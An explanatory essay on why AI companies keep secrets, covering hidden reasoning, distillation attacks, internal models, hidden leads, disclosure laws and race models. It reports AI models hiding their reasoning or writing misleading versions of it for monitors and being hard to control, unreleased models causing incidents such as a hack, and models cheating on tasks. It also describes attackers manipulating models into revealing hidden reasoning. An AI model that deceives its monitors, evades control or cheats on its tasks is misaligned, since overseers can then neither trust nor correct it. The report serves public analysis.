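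## Is secrecy at AI companies meant to prevent theft or to avoid alarm?

Most of the visible secrecy at AI companies seems meant to prevent theft, since the companies hide how they build their models but publicize how good the models are. Some of the secrecy also has a safety purpose. There is much less sign that companies hide how good their models are to keep rivals from speeding up, though outsiders wouldn't know if a company had successfully hidden a lead.

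### Signs that separate the motives

The battery company in the earlier example could boast about its cell if it feared only copying, but not if it also feared alarming its rival. The table shows what we would expect to see from an AI company with each fear.

| | Fear of theft | Fear of alarming rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | Publishes results but not methods | Hides or understates results |
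| Briefings to governments | Reports attempted thefts and asks for help | Says little, because officials may leak |
| Staff rules | Few people can open the code and weights | Few people know how good the best model is |
| After a rival learns of the lead | Keeps hiding the methods | Has little reason left to stay silent |

Anthropic's handling of its first Claude mostly fits the aim of avoiding alarm. The company was careful about demonstrating the model, and it began selling Claude once ChatGPT had already started a race among AI companies.

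These signs can mislead. A company that fears alarming its rivals may still boast because attracting investors matters more to it. A company that tells officials nothing may fear regulation. And one that fears both theft and alarm will hide both its methods and its results, so outsiders can't tell which fear matters more.

### Technical reports, papers and weights

In March 2023, OpenAI published a 98-page paper on its new model, GPT-4, that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The paper attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, as quoted in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the main reason was to keep competitors from replicating its work quickly, according to *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*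 (Kahn, 2023). He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became more dangerous.

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it advertised the model's results, including its score on a simulated bar exam. Two months earlier, Altman had said that people waiting for GPT-4 were "begging to be disappointed". He was denying rumours that it would be AGI, and a company about to launch a product has good reason not to let customers expect too much. He was therefore not necessarily understating what GPT-4 could do, although OpenAI must already have had the model, since it spent about six months refining it after its initial training.

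OpenAI's rivals have long known that models like GPT-6 Astra are possible, but OpenAI still hides its methods. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training and more than 60 on test results.

Google DeepMind has become more secretive about its research papers. It delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One DeepMind researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing its work on the transformer today. A delay makes sense as protection against copying, because methods lose value as the field moves on.

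But DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company blocked papers in which its Gemini models compared badly with competitors. A company trying to look less threatening would have wanted to publish those papers. Google was probably protecting its reputation at a time when investors worried that it had fallen behind.

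AI companies may also keep some details of safety tests secret to avoid criticism. In 2025, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat competing models by "meaningful margins", but took three weeks to publish a six-page document about the model. British lawmakers complained that the document contained no substantive detail about outside tests, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google also wouldn't confirm whether government agencies had taken part in the tests. Hiding such details does little to prevent copying, and Google had already announced the model's lead over its rivals.

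Weights need more protection than papers because a thief who copies them has the whole model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. The lowest keeps out hobbyists, and the highest would withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google has said that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second level. The threat is real, since in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. But a company can protect its weights without hiding what its model can do, so we can't tell from its security whether it fears alarming its rivals.

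### Hidden reasoning and copied answers

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users see only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, safety monitoring and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding the full version. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI didn't train it to keep its reasoning polite or harmless, and didn't want to show that reasoning to users.

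The same announcement revealed a lot about o1's abilities. On a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI also published graphs showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and with more time to think. Rivals could see from these graphs that the approach was feasible and worth trying. A company afraid of spurring them on would have hidden the graphs before hiding the model's reasoning.

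DeepSeek released R1 four months later and let users read its reasoning. OpenAI's rivals knew by then that such models worked, but OpenAI kept protecting its reasoning text, which is what a company that feared copying would do.

Rivals can use that text for distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with it. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it.

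Anthropic's main public argument against distillation is that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent people from using Claude to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the same reason. Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens American export controls by helping Chinese companies catch up. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly warns that distillation helps China remain an "even faster follower". This second argument reflects a fear of losing a lead through copying, and neither argument depends on the rival being unaware of the lead.

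OpenAI now also presents the problem as one of safety in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the company trained small models on programming and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. This supports OpenAI's claim that the full reasoning text helps copiers, but it equally supports a purely commercial reason for hiding that text.

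The defences have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes outsiders who manipulated its models into revealing hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption. O'Shei reports that such attempts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests but only 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now checks what its models send to outside software for leaked reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI also discards the reasoning that followed, so the user can't ask the model to explain that reasoning under a new pretext. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

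O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent starts doing something destructive, its reasoning is often the first warning. If he is right, hiding the reasoning prevents some misuse by copiers but makes accidents more likely for customers.

The companies have been open with governments about this. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI also described its defences in a letter to Congress. Anthropic shares technical evidence with authorities, cloud companies and other AI developers. Reporting thefts fits the table's description of a company that fears them. It also helps Anthropic make the case for export controls, which it supports, because the company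 can argue that Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both use unreleased models internally that are far more powerful than anything they sell. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

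OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

In its reply, Anthropic identifies a weakness in the safety argument for internal-only models. A model that nobody can control may do damage even if only the company uses it. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company worried mainly about safety would therefore also restrict its own use of such a model.

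A company that mainly wanted a research tool its competitors lacked would use its best model as much as possible while refusing to sell it. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell rivals a system that could speed up its own research. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed raised the same concern. Google already had an internal coding assistant in 2025, trained on its own data. To tell this motive apart from caution, outsiders would need to know how much the company uses the model, not just whether it has released it.

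Companies also have commercial reasons to oppose restricting models to a few users. In April 2026, the month Anthropic limited access to Mythos, OpenAI published a cybersecurity plan in which it argued for giving advanced abilities to many more defenders, rather than a small number of selected organisations. OpenAI could sell access to those additional defenders.

A company might instead keep a model internal to avoid a public or government reaction. Delaney and Acharya warn that an AI disaster could provoke a backlash like the one after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when construction of new American reactors stalled until 2013. Not releasing a dangerous model makes some disasters less likely, but hiding its existence would only postpone the reaction, and might make it worse if the secret came out.

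Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to be hiding that its internal models are powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the company publicized the proof. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. The companies could have kept these proofs to themselves if they had wanted to avoid alarming rivals. Axios also found more than two dozen people, some outside the companies, who knew about the internal debates, so the models' strength can't be very closely guarded.

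### The case for a secret intelligence explosion

Companies may become more secretive if AI starts to improve itself quickly. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers a company whose AI systems do AI research so well that they soon surpass people in almost everything. It calls a secret intelligence explosion of this kind somewhat unlikely but plausible.

The company in the essay might keep its progress secret because officials who learned how fast it was moving might take it over, or shut it down in response to public panic. But a government could also insist on secrecy itself, as governments do with most large military projects. Fear of theft would grow too, because a foreign state that stole a model capable of AI research could quickly close the gap.

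The company would also want its competitors to stop racing. It might try showing them that they had already lost, but according to the essay this would make them "double down", because the winner might take everything. In the simplest patent races, however, a laggard with little chance of winning a winner-take-all prize should quit. The essay's prediction is more convincing if the competitors think they can still overtake the leader, or fear its victory too much to give up.

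The essay's most original argument is that AI workers could keep secrets better than people. They can't leave their workplace, and a company can record everything they write, question them as often as it likes and erase their memories. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of them, so the company could move junior staff to other projects, which would avoid a suspicious wave of departures. It could also use AI to monitor the remaining employees' computers. We would expect these measures from a company that wants few people to know how good its models are.

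Money would be harder to hide. The essay's rough guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, which a company might raise by selling weaker models or giving a few rich clients, such as trading firms, limited access to better ones. This may be far too low, since Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $895 billion, although much of that will pay for serving customers.

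An employee who tried to warn the public might not be believed, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. One reader of the essay suggested that a company could stage false leaks so that people would ignore a real one. The company could also say that it hadn't released a new product because its model cheated too much on its tasks, so a cover story can sound the same as a real safety problem. But the fears in the Axios report come from employees, and those who think executives will put profits ahead of safety are unlikely to be helping them with a cover story.

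When the essay appeared, companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. That has changed, but the companies have not become as secretive as the essay imagined. Anthropic has told investors that dramatically faster progress may be imminent. Both companies also told the National Security Agency about their code-breaking work, and the government then asked them to pause, which is the kind of interference the company in the essay would stay silent to avoid. The companies may have left things out of these disclosures, but fear of state control has not kept them from admitting to some alarming progress.

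### When protecting a secret gives it away

Measures against theft can alarm a rival. If a company suddenly moves a project into a guarded building and stops its researchers from publishing, outsiders may conclude that it has something worth stealing. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov came to a similar conclusion during the Second World War when he noticed that American physics journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission.

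Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company has made a breakthrough. Suppose also that companies with a breakthrough visibly tighten their security 80 percent of the time, and companies without one do so 20 percent of the time. When the rival sees tighter security, its estimate rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though no information about the breakthrough itself has leaked.

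Tighter security may still be worth it. Suppose theft would shorten the leader's lead by eight months, and a rival speeding up would shorten it by three. If new measures cut the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent, they save 2.4 months of the lead on average. If they also make the rival 30 percentage points more likely to speed up, the leader loses 0.9 months on average, so it should adopt them. But if they cut the chance of theft only from 15 to 5 percent and the rival reacts the same way, they save just 0.8 months, and the leader is slightly better off without them.

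A company can avoid this problem by adopting strict security before it has anything special to protect, or by applying the same rules to everything, as the US Defense Department did with its space launches in 1962. DeepMind's six-month delay could work similarly if it applied to enough papers, because any one missing paper would reveal little.

Trying not to alarm rivals can make theft easier. To look as if nothing has changed, a company has to keep publishing papers and releasing products, and competitors can learn from both. It may also hesitate to report a theft to the police or warn other companies, because doing so would reveal that it had something valuable.

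Good security can make a company more willing to boast. If it is confident that nobody can steal its weights or extract its model's reasoning, it has less to fear from attracting attention. But a boast that doesn't help anyone copy the model, such as a proof of a famous theorem, still shows competitors how far behind they are.

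## How long could a lead in AI stay hidden?

An AI company that never boasts still leaves signs that it is ahead. In 2026, a leading American company could probably keep its competitors from noticing a large lead for a few months at most. They might not learn how large it was until the company released a product, and the methods behind the lead could stay secret even longer.

### Buildings, people and results

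The earliest signs are data centres. A big one usually takes a year or more to build, and outsiders can follow its construction through planning applications, power contracts and satellite pictures. They can sometimes see whether it is running. In 2025, an environmental group published thermal images showing 33 gas turbines giving off heat at the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But a rival can't tell from a building whether the models inside work well.

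Chip purchases also show up early, because companies order far ahead. They set a rough limit on the size of the models a company can train, but they don't reveal how efficiently it uses the chips. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, thinks efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A lead gained through efficiency would hardly show in a company's chip orders.

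A researcher who changes jobs can tell the new employer that a lead exists, roughly how big it is and something about how the old employer got it. Contracts forbid passing on trade secrets, but California law generally lets people join a competitor straight away. A company's hiring reveals less about its lead, since every AI company wants the same specialists.

Suppose each person who knows about a lead has a 1 percent chance of giving it away in any month. If 100 people know, the secret has a 37 percent chance of lasting one month and a 5 percent chance of lasting three. If only ten know, it has a 74 percent chance of lasting three months. A company can therefore keep a lead secret much longer by telling fewer people, but it is hard to train and test a frontier model with only ten people.

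Accidental leaks can happen at any time, and what they reveal depends on luck. According to Delaney and Acharya, security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases in January 2025, and that July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Leaked information about Mythos indicated that it belonged to a new tier of models, larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models.

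Spies could learn everything, including the weights, as soon as a model exists. A thief who wants to catch up with the leader has to steal the model then, because by the time it is released the leader may have a better one. An evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. One evaluator, METR (2026), disclosed that attackers stole a key to some public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

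Competitors can learn how good a model is within hours of its release by buying access and testing it. They can't do this during the deployment lag, the time a model exists inside a company before its release. Mythos was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

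Published results can reveal a model sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous LessWrong forum user gw (2026) guessed that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its initial training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if the guess is right, competitors had about two months' notice. They learned that OpenAI had something much better than its products, though a single proof doesn't show how good a model is at other work.

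### How far apart public models are

Most published estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on sale. The main developers of open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap also gives a rough idea of how far Chinese companies are behind American ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that puts old and new models on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists similar comparisons of its own in *Open-weight models*, including one from October 2026 of hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested models' cybersecurity skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

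| Source | Open-weight model | What the test covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Overall ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | Overall ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
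| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

The size of the gap depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

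Leads among the best models are short as well. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its overall index for about a year after the model's release in March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### Why the real lead may be larger or smaller

These comparisons leave out everything the companies haven't released. If both competitors hold models back, then

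real lead = public gap + leader's deployment lag − laggard's deployment lag

The gap between public models can differ from the real lead because companies hold models internally for different lengths of time before release. If a laggard's public models are three months behind, but the leader held its models for four months and the laggard held its own for one, the real lead is six months. If the leader held its models for one month and the laggard for four, they are level. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

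Another limitation is that the comparisons measure how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level, while a lead, as defined at the start, is the time the laggard would need to catch up. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. A laggard that gains 5 points a month would need more than six months to close that gap, about twice the 93-day figure.

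The best evidence about internal models comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable models at the time and read the models' full reasoning. According to a summary of the report, METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May.

The companies may still have been hiding a lead in March. METR made the comparison with what the public knew two to three months after the tests, by which time Anthropic had announced Mythos. Mythos was already in use inside Anthropic by late February, so it was probably one of the models METR tested. The finding therefore suggests that any secret lead that winter had become public by mid-May. It also covers a period before the much stronger internal models that Axios reported in November.

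METR's later work at Anthropic, published in November, included scores for some unnamed, unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, an anonymous reader (dprkay, 2026) noticed that two of these models had the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the pace of 29 points a year. The reader took them to be other versions of the public models and guessed that a third, which scored much higher, belonged to the Mythos family. A competitor with its own data could presumably make better guesses.

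The hidden models also obscured the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. With the internal models included, he estimates that recent progress has been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so outsiders may soon have trouble judging even the public models.

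### What OpenAI and Anthropic now publish

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower number is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He wants companies to agree on loss thresholds that each would cross only after improving its ability to understand and monitor its models.

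According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms for each token (a word or part of a word), GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47 percent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

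Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. At the new pace OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, rather than the almost three years it would have needed at the old pace.

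A rival can't copy anything from these figures, but it can learn from them how worried it should be. They show that pretraining still brings gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as evidence from a closed laboratory against the view that pretraining was reaching its limits. News that further gains are feasible could lead a competitor to move money back into pretraining. The chart also includes an unnamed internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI revealed that it had a hidden lead over its own products.

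The record also shows past weakness. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the models came out nearly three years apart. A rival that had judged OpenAI by its chip purchases in those years would have overestimated its pretraining. gw suspects that OpenAI then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, part of the steep fall is a one-time recovery, and a rival that expected the fall to continue would be overly alarmed.

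Competitors also can't easily compare OpenAI's numbers with their own. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, and loss depends partly on how a model divides text into tokens. The loss also doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability.

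Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called OpenAI's record a valuable contribution and said he was "responding in kind". He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies that had reached a limit could also turn to reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or use the wait to find better ways to train.

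In Kocourek's model, firms keep quiet once a rival has revealed its progress, but Anthropic disclosed its own progress after OpenAI did. This is probably because both companies, unlike firms in the model, say they want to slow the race, and a company that calls for joint limits needs a way to show where it stands. Commentators had also publicly urged Anthropic to match OpenAI's disclosure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

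Outsiders can now publish some of what they see inside AI companies. Companies could remove any non-public information about themselves from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but they couldn't veto the whole report. They could also have left the project without a public announcement. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report would have been little help to a competitor trying to work out who was ahead.

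The terms have since changed. Anthropic could still veto publication when METR staff reviewed part of one of its risk reports in October 2026, though it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That month, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

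METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such redactions can hide. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could refer to methods that rivals might copy or to progress that might spur them on. The redactions were probably meant mainly to prevent copying, because Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion most likely to alarm a competitor, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

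The assessment did find what may be a slight understatement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered a higher one plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had a reason unrelated to rivals to prefer the lower figure, because its safety policy imposes extra requirements once AI dramatically accelerates its progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

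METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access. It acknowledged in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to be tactful, so a rival should allow for that when reading its reports.

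### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal models. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Act also bars companies from punishing employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Developers have to publish a report on a new frontier model only when they release it.

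As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 calculations in training. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether using a model to write the code for the next commercial model counts as essential. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies such unclear scope as one way internal systems can escape oversight.

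These laws give officials information without giving it to competitors. A company could obey all of them and still hide a lead from its rivals, as long as the officials kept the secret.

### Should companies have to release a model before using it?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants a law that would close most of the gap between companies' internal and public models. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that the model must also be publicly available for at least 90 days before the company can use it that way. A company could still keep a model private, but it couldn't use that model to extend its lead.

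Patel expects the gap to widen without such a rule. When progress speeds up, a delay of the same length hides a bigger difference in ability. The delay may also grow, because releasing a model takes work that doesn't advance a company's research, such as building safeguards and user interfaces, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and teaching the model to design slides. If each release threatens more jobs, companies may fear that the public or the government will turn against them. They also have less to gain from selling today's models than from being first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

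One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel would give companies time to add safeguards, and would let public versions refuse to do advanced AI research. But he argues that a company that can't control a model well enough to release it certainly shouldn't let it build the next model, because that requires solving all the same problems and more.

This answer works better for models that might escape control than for models that people might misuse. A company can usually trust its own researchers not to make a biological weapon, so a model that strangers could trick into helping with one might be reasonably safe inside the company and still unsafe to sell. Public use would also be a poor test of how a model behaves in AI research if the public version refused to do that research.

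The rule could set a leader back if its foreign rivals ignored it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best American models in early December, almost exactly as long as the wait Patel proposes. The leader wouldn't lose all that time, since its staff could keep working with older models. But competitors could test each new model, and perhaps train their own on its answers, while its developer was still waiting to use it for research.

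Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a new model. Companies train many versions from the same pretraining, and a company that had released an early version might claim that a much better later version was the same model. To check, someone would need to see which models the company's researchers were using, so the rule would depend on the kind of inside access that METR has only recently gained.

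## Does hiding a lead make a dangerous race safer?

Hiding a lead can make a race safer if a rival would cut corners to win once it learned how close it was. But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, because each has to worry that the other is racing in private. Now that the heads of several AI companies say they want to slow down, the second effect probably matters more.

In the races described so far, the worst that could happen to a competitor was losing or being attacked. The models in this section add a technology that can cause a disaster for everyone, including the winner.

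### Cutting corners when the race is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At full enmity, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

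Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can't choose a safety level above 0.3 without giving the laggard a way to win. If it chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and even a small chance of success is better for the laggard than losing.

When teams know only their own capabilities, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes risks. A reckless winner is then likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also be reckless if they are close in capability.

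The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from zero to the maximum shown.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | Full | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | Half | 50% | 78% | 67% |

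Complete ignorance is safest, but a company can hardly avoid learning how good its own researchers are, so in practice the choice is between the last two columns. Secrecy is safer in the first two rows, but openness is safer in the third, where teams dislike each other less and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals would need for an agreement.

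In this model, the smallest advantage guarantees a win, which makes cutting corners unusually tempting. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races in which luck also affects who wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

Suppose two equally capable states both take full precautions, and each values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.1 and a disaster at 0. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one lowers its safety level to 0.9, it accepts a 10 percent chance of disaster if it wins. When decisiveness is 1, this raises its chance of winning only from 50 to 52 percent, and its expected payoff falls to 0.52. When decisiveness is 6, its chance of winning rises to 65 percent and its expected payoff to 0.62, so it lowers its safety level.

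In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but take more risks if they learn they are close. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, these effects balance when decisiveness is about 6. Openness is safer below that level, and secrecy is safer above it. When decisiveness is close to zero, states take full precautions whatever they know, because cutting corners gains them almost nothing.

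The historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues are less convincing than their model. In October 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans had been ahead without knowing it, as they were in the wartime race with Germany. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by proving what it really had.

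They contrast this with Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched the same month. President Eisenhower had not been hurrying the American satellite programme, but after Sputnik he gave it priority, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, on the other hand, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting any rival to build its own, though probably none of its neighbours could have.

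These examples show that a real or imaginary lead can make a rival speed up. They are poor evidence about safety, because none of them shows a state taking fewer precautions after learning where it stood. The model also leaves out higher spending by a rival, which is the response a leader usually hopes to avoid by hiding its lead. Each state's capability and budget are fixed in the model, so a state that learns it is behind can only change how careful it is.

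It is also hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend openness at least in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which methods will work. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Three years later, AI does a growing share of AI research. If extra effort now brings progress more predictably, the race has become more decisive, and it is more dangerous to tell close rivals how near they are.

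### What volunteers did when they fell behind

Both of these models assume that competitors calculate the risks correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and had each play a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

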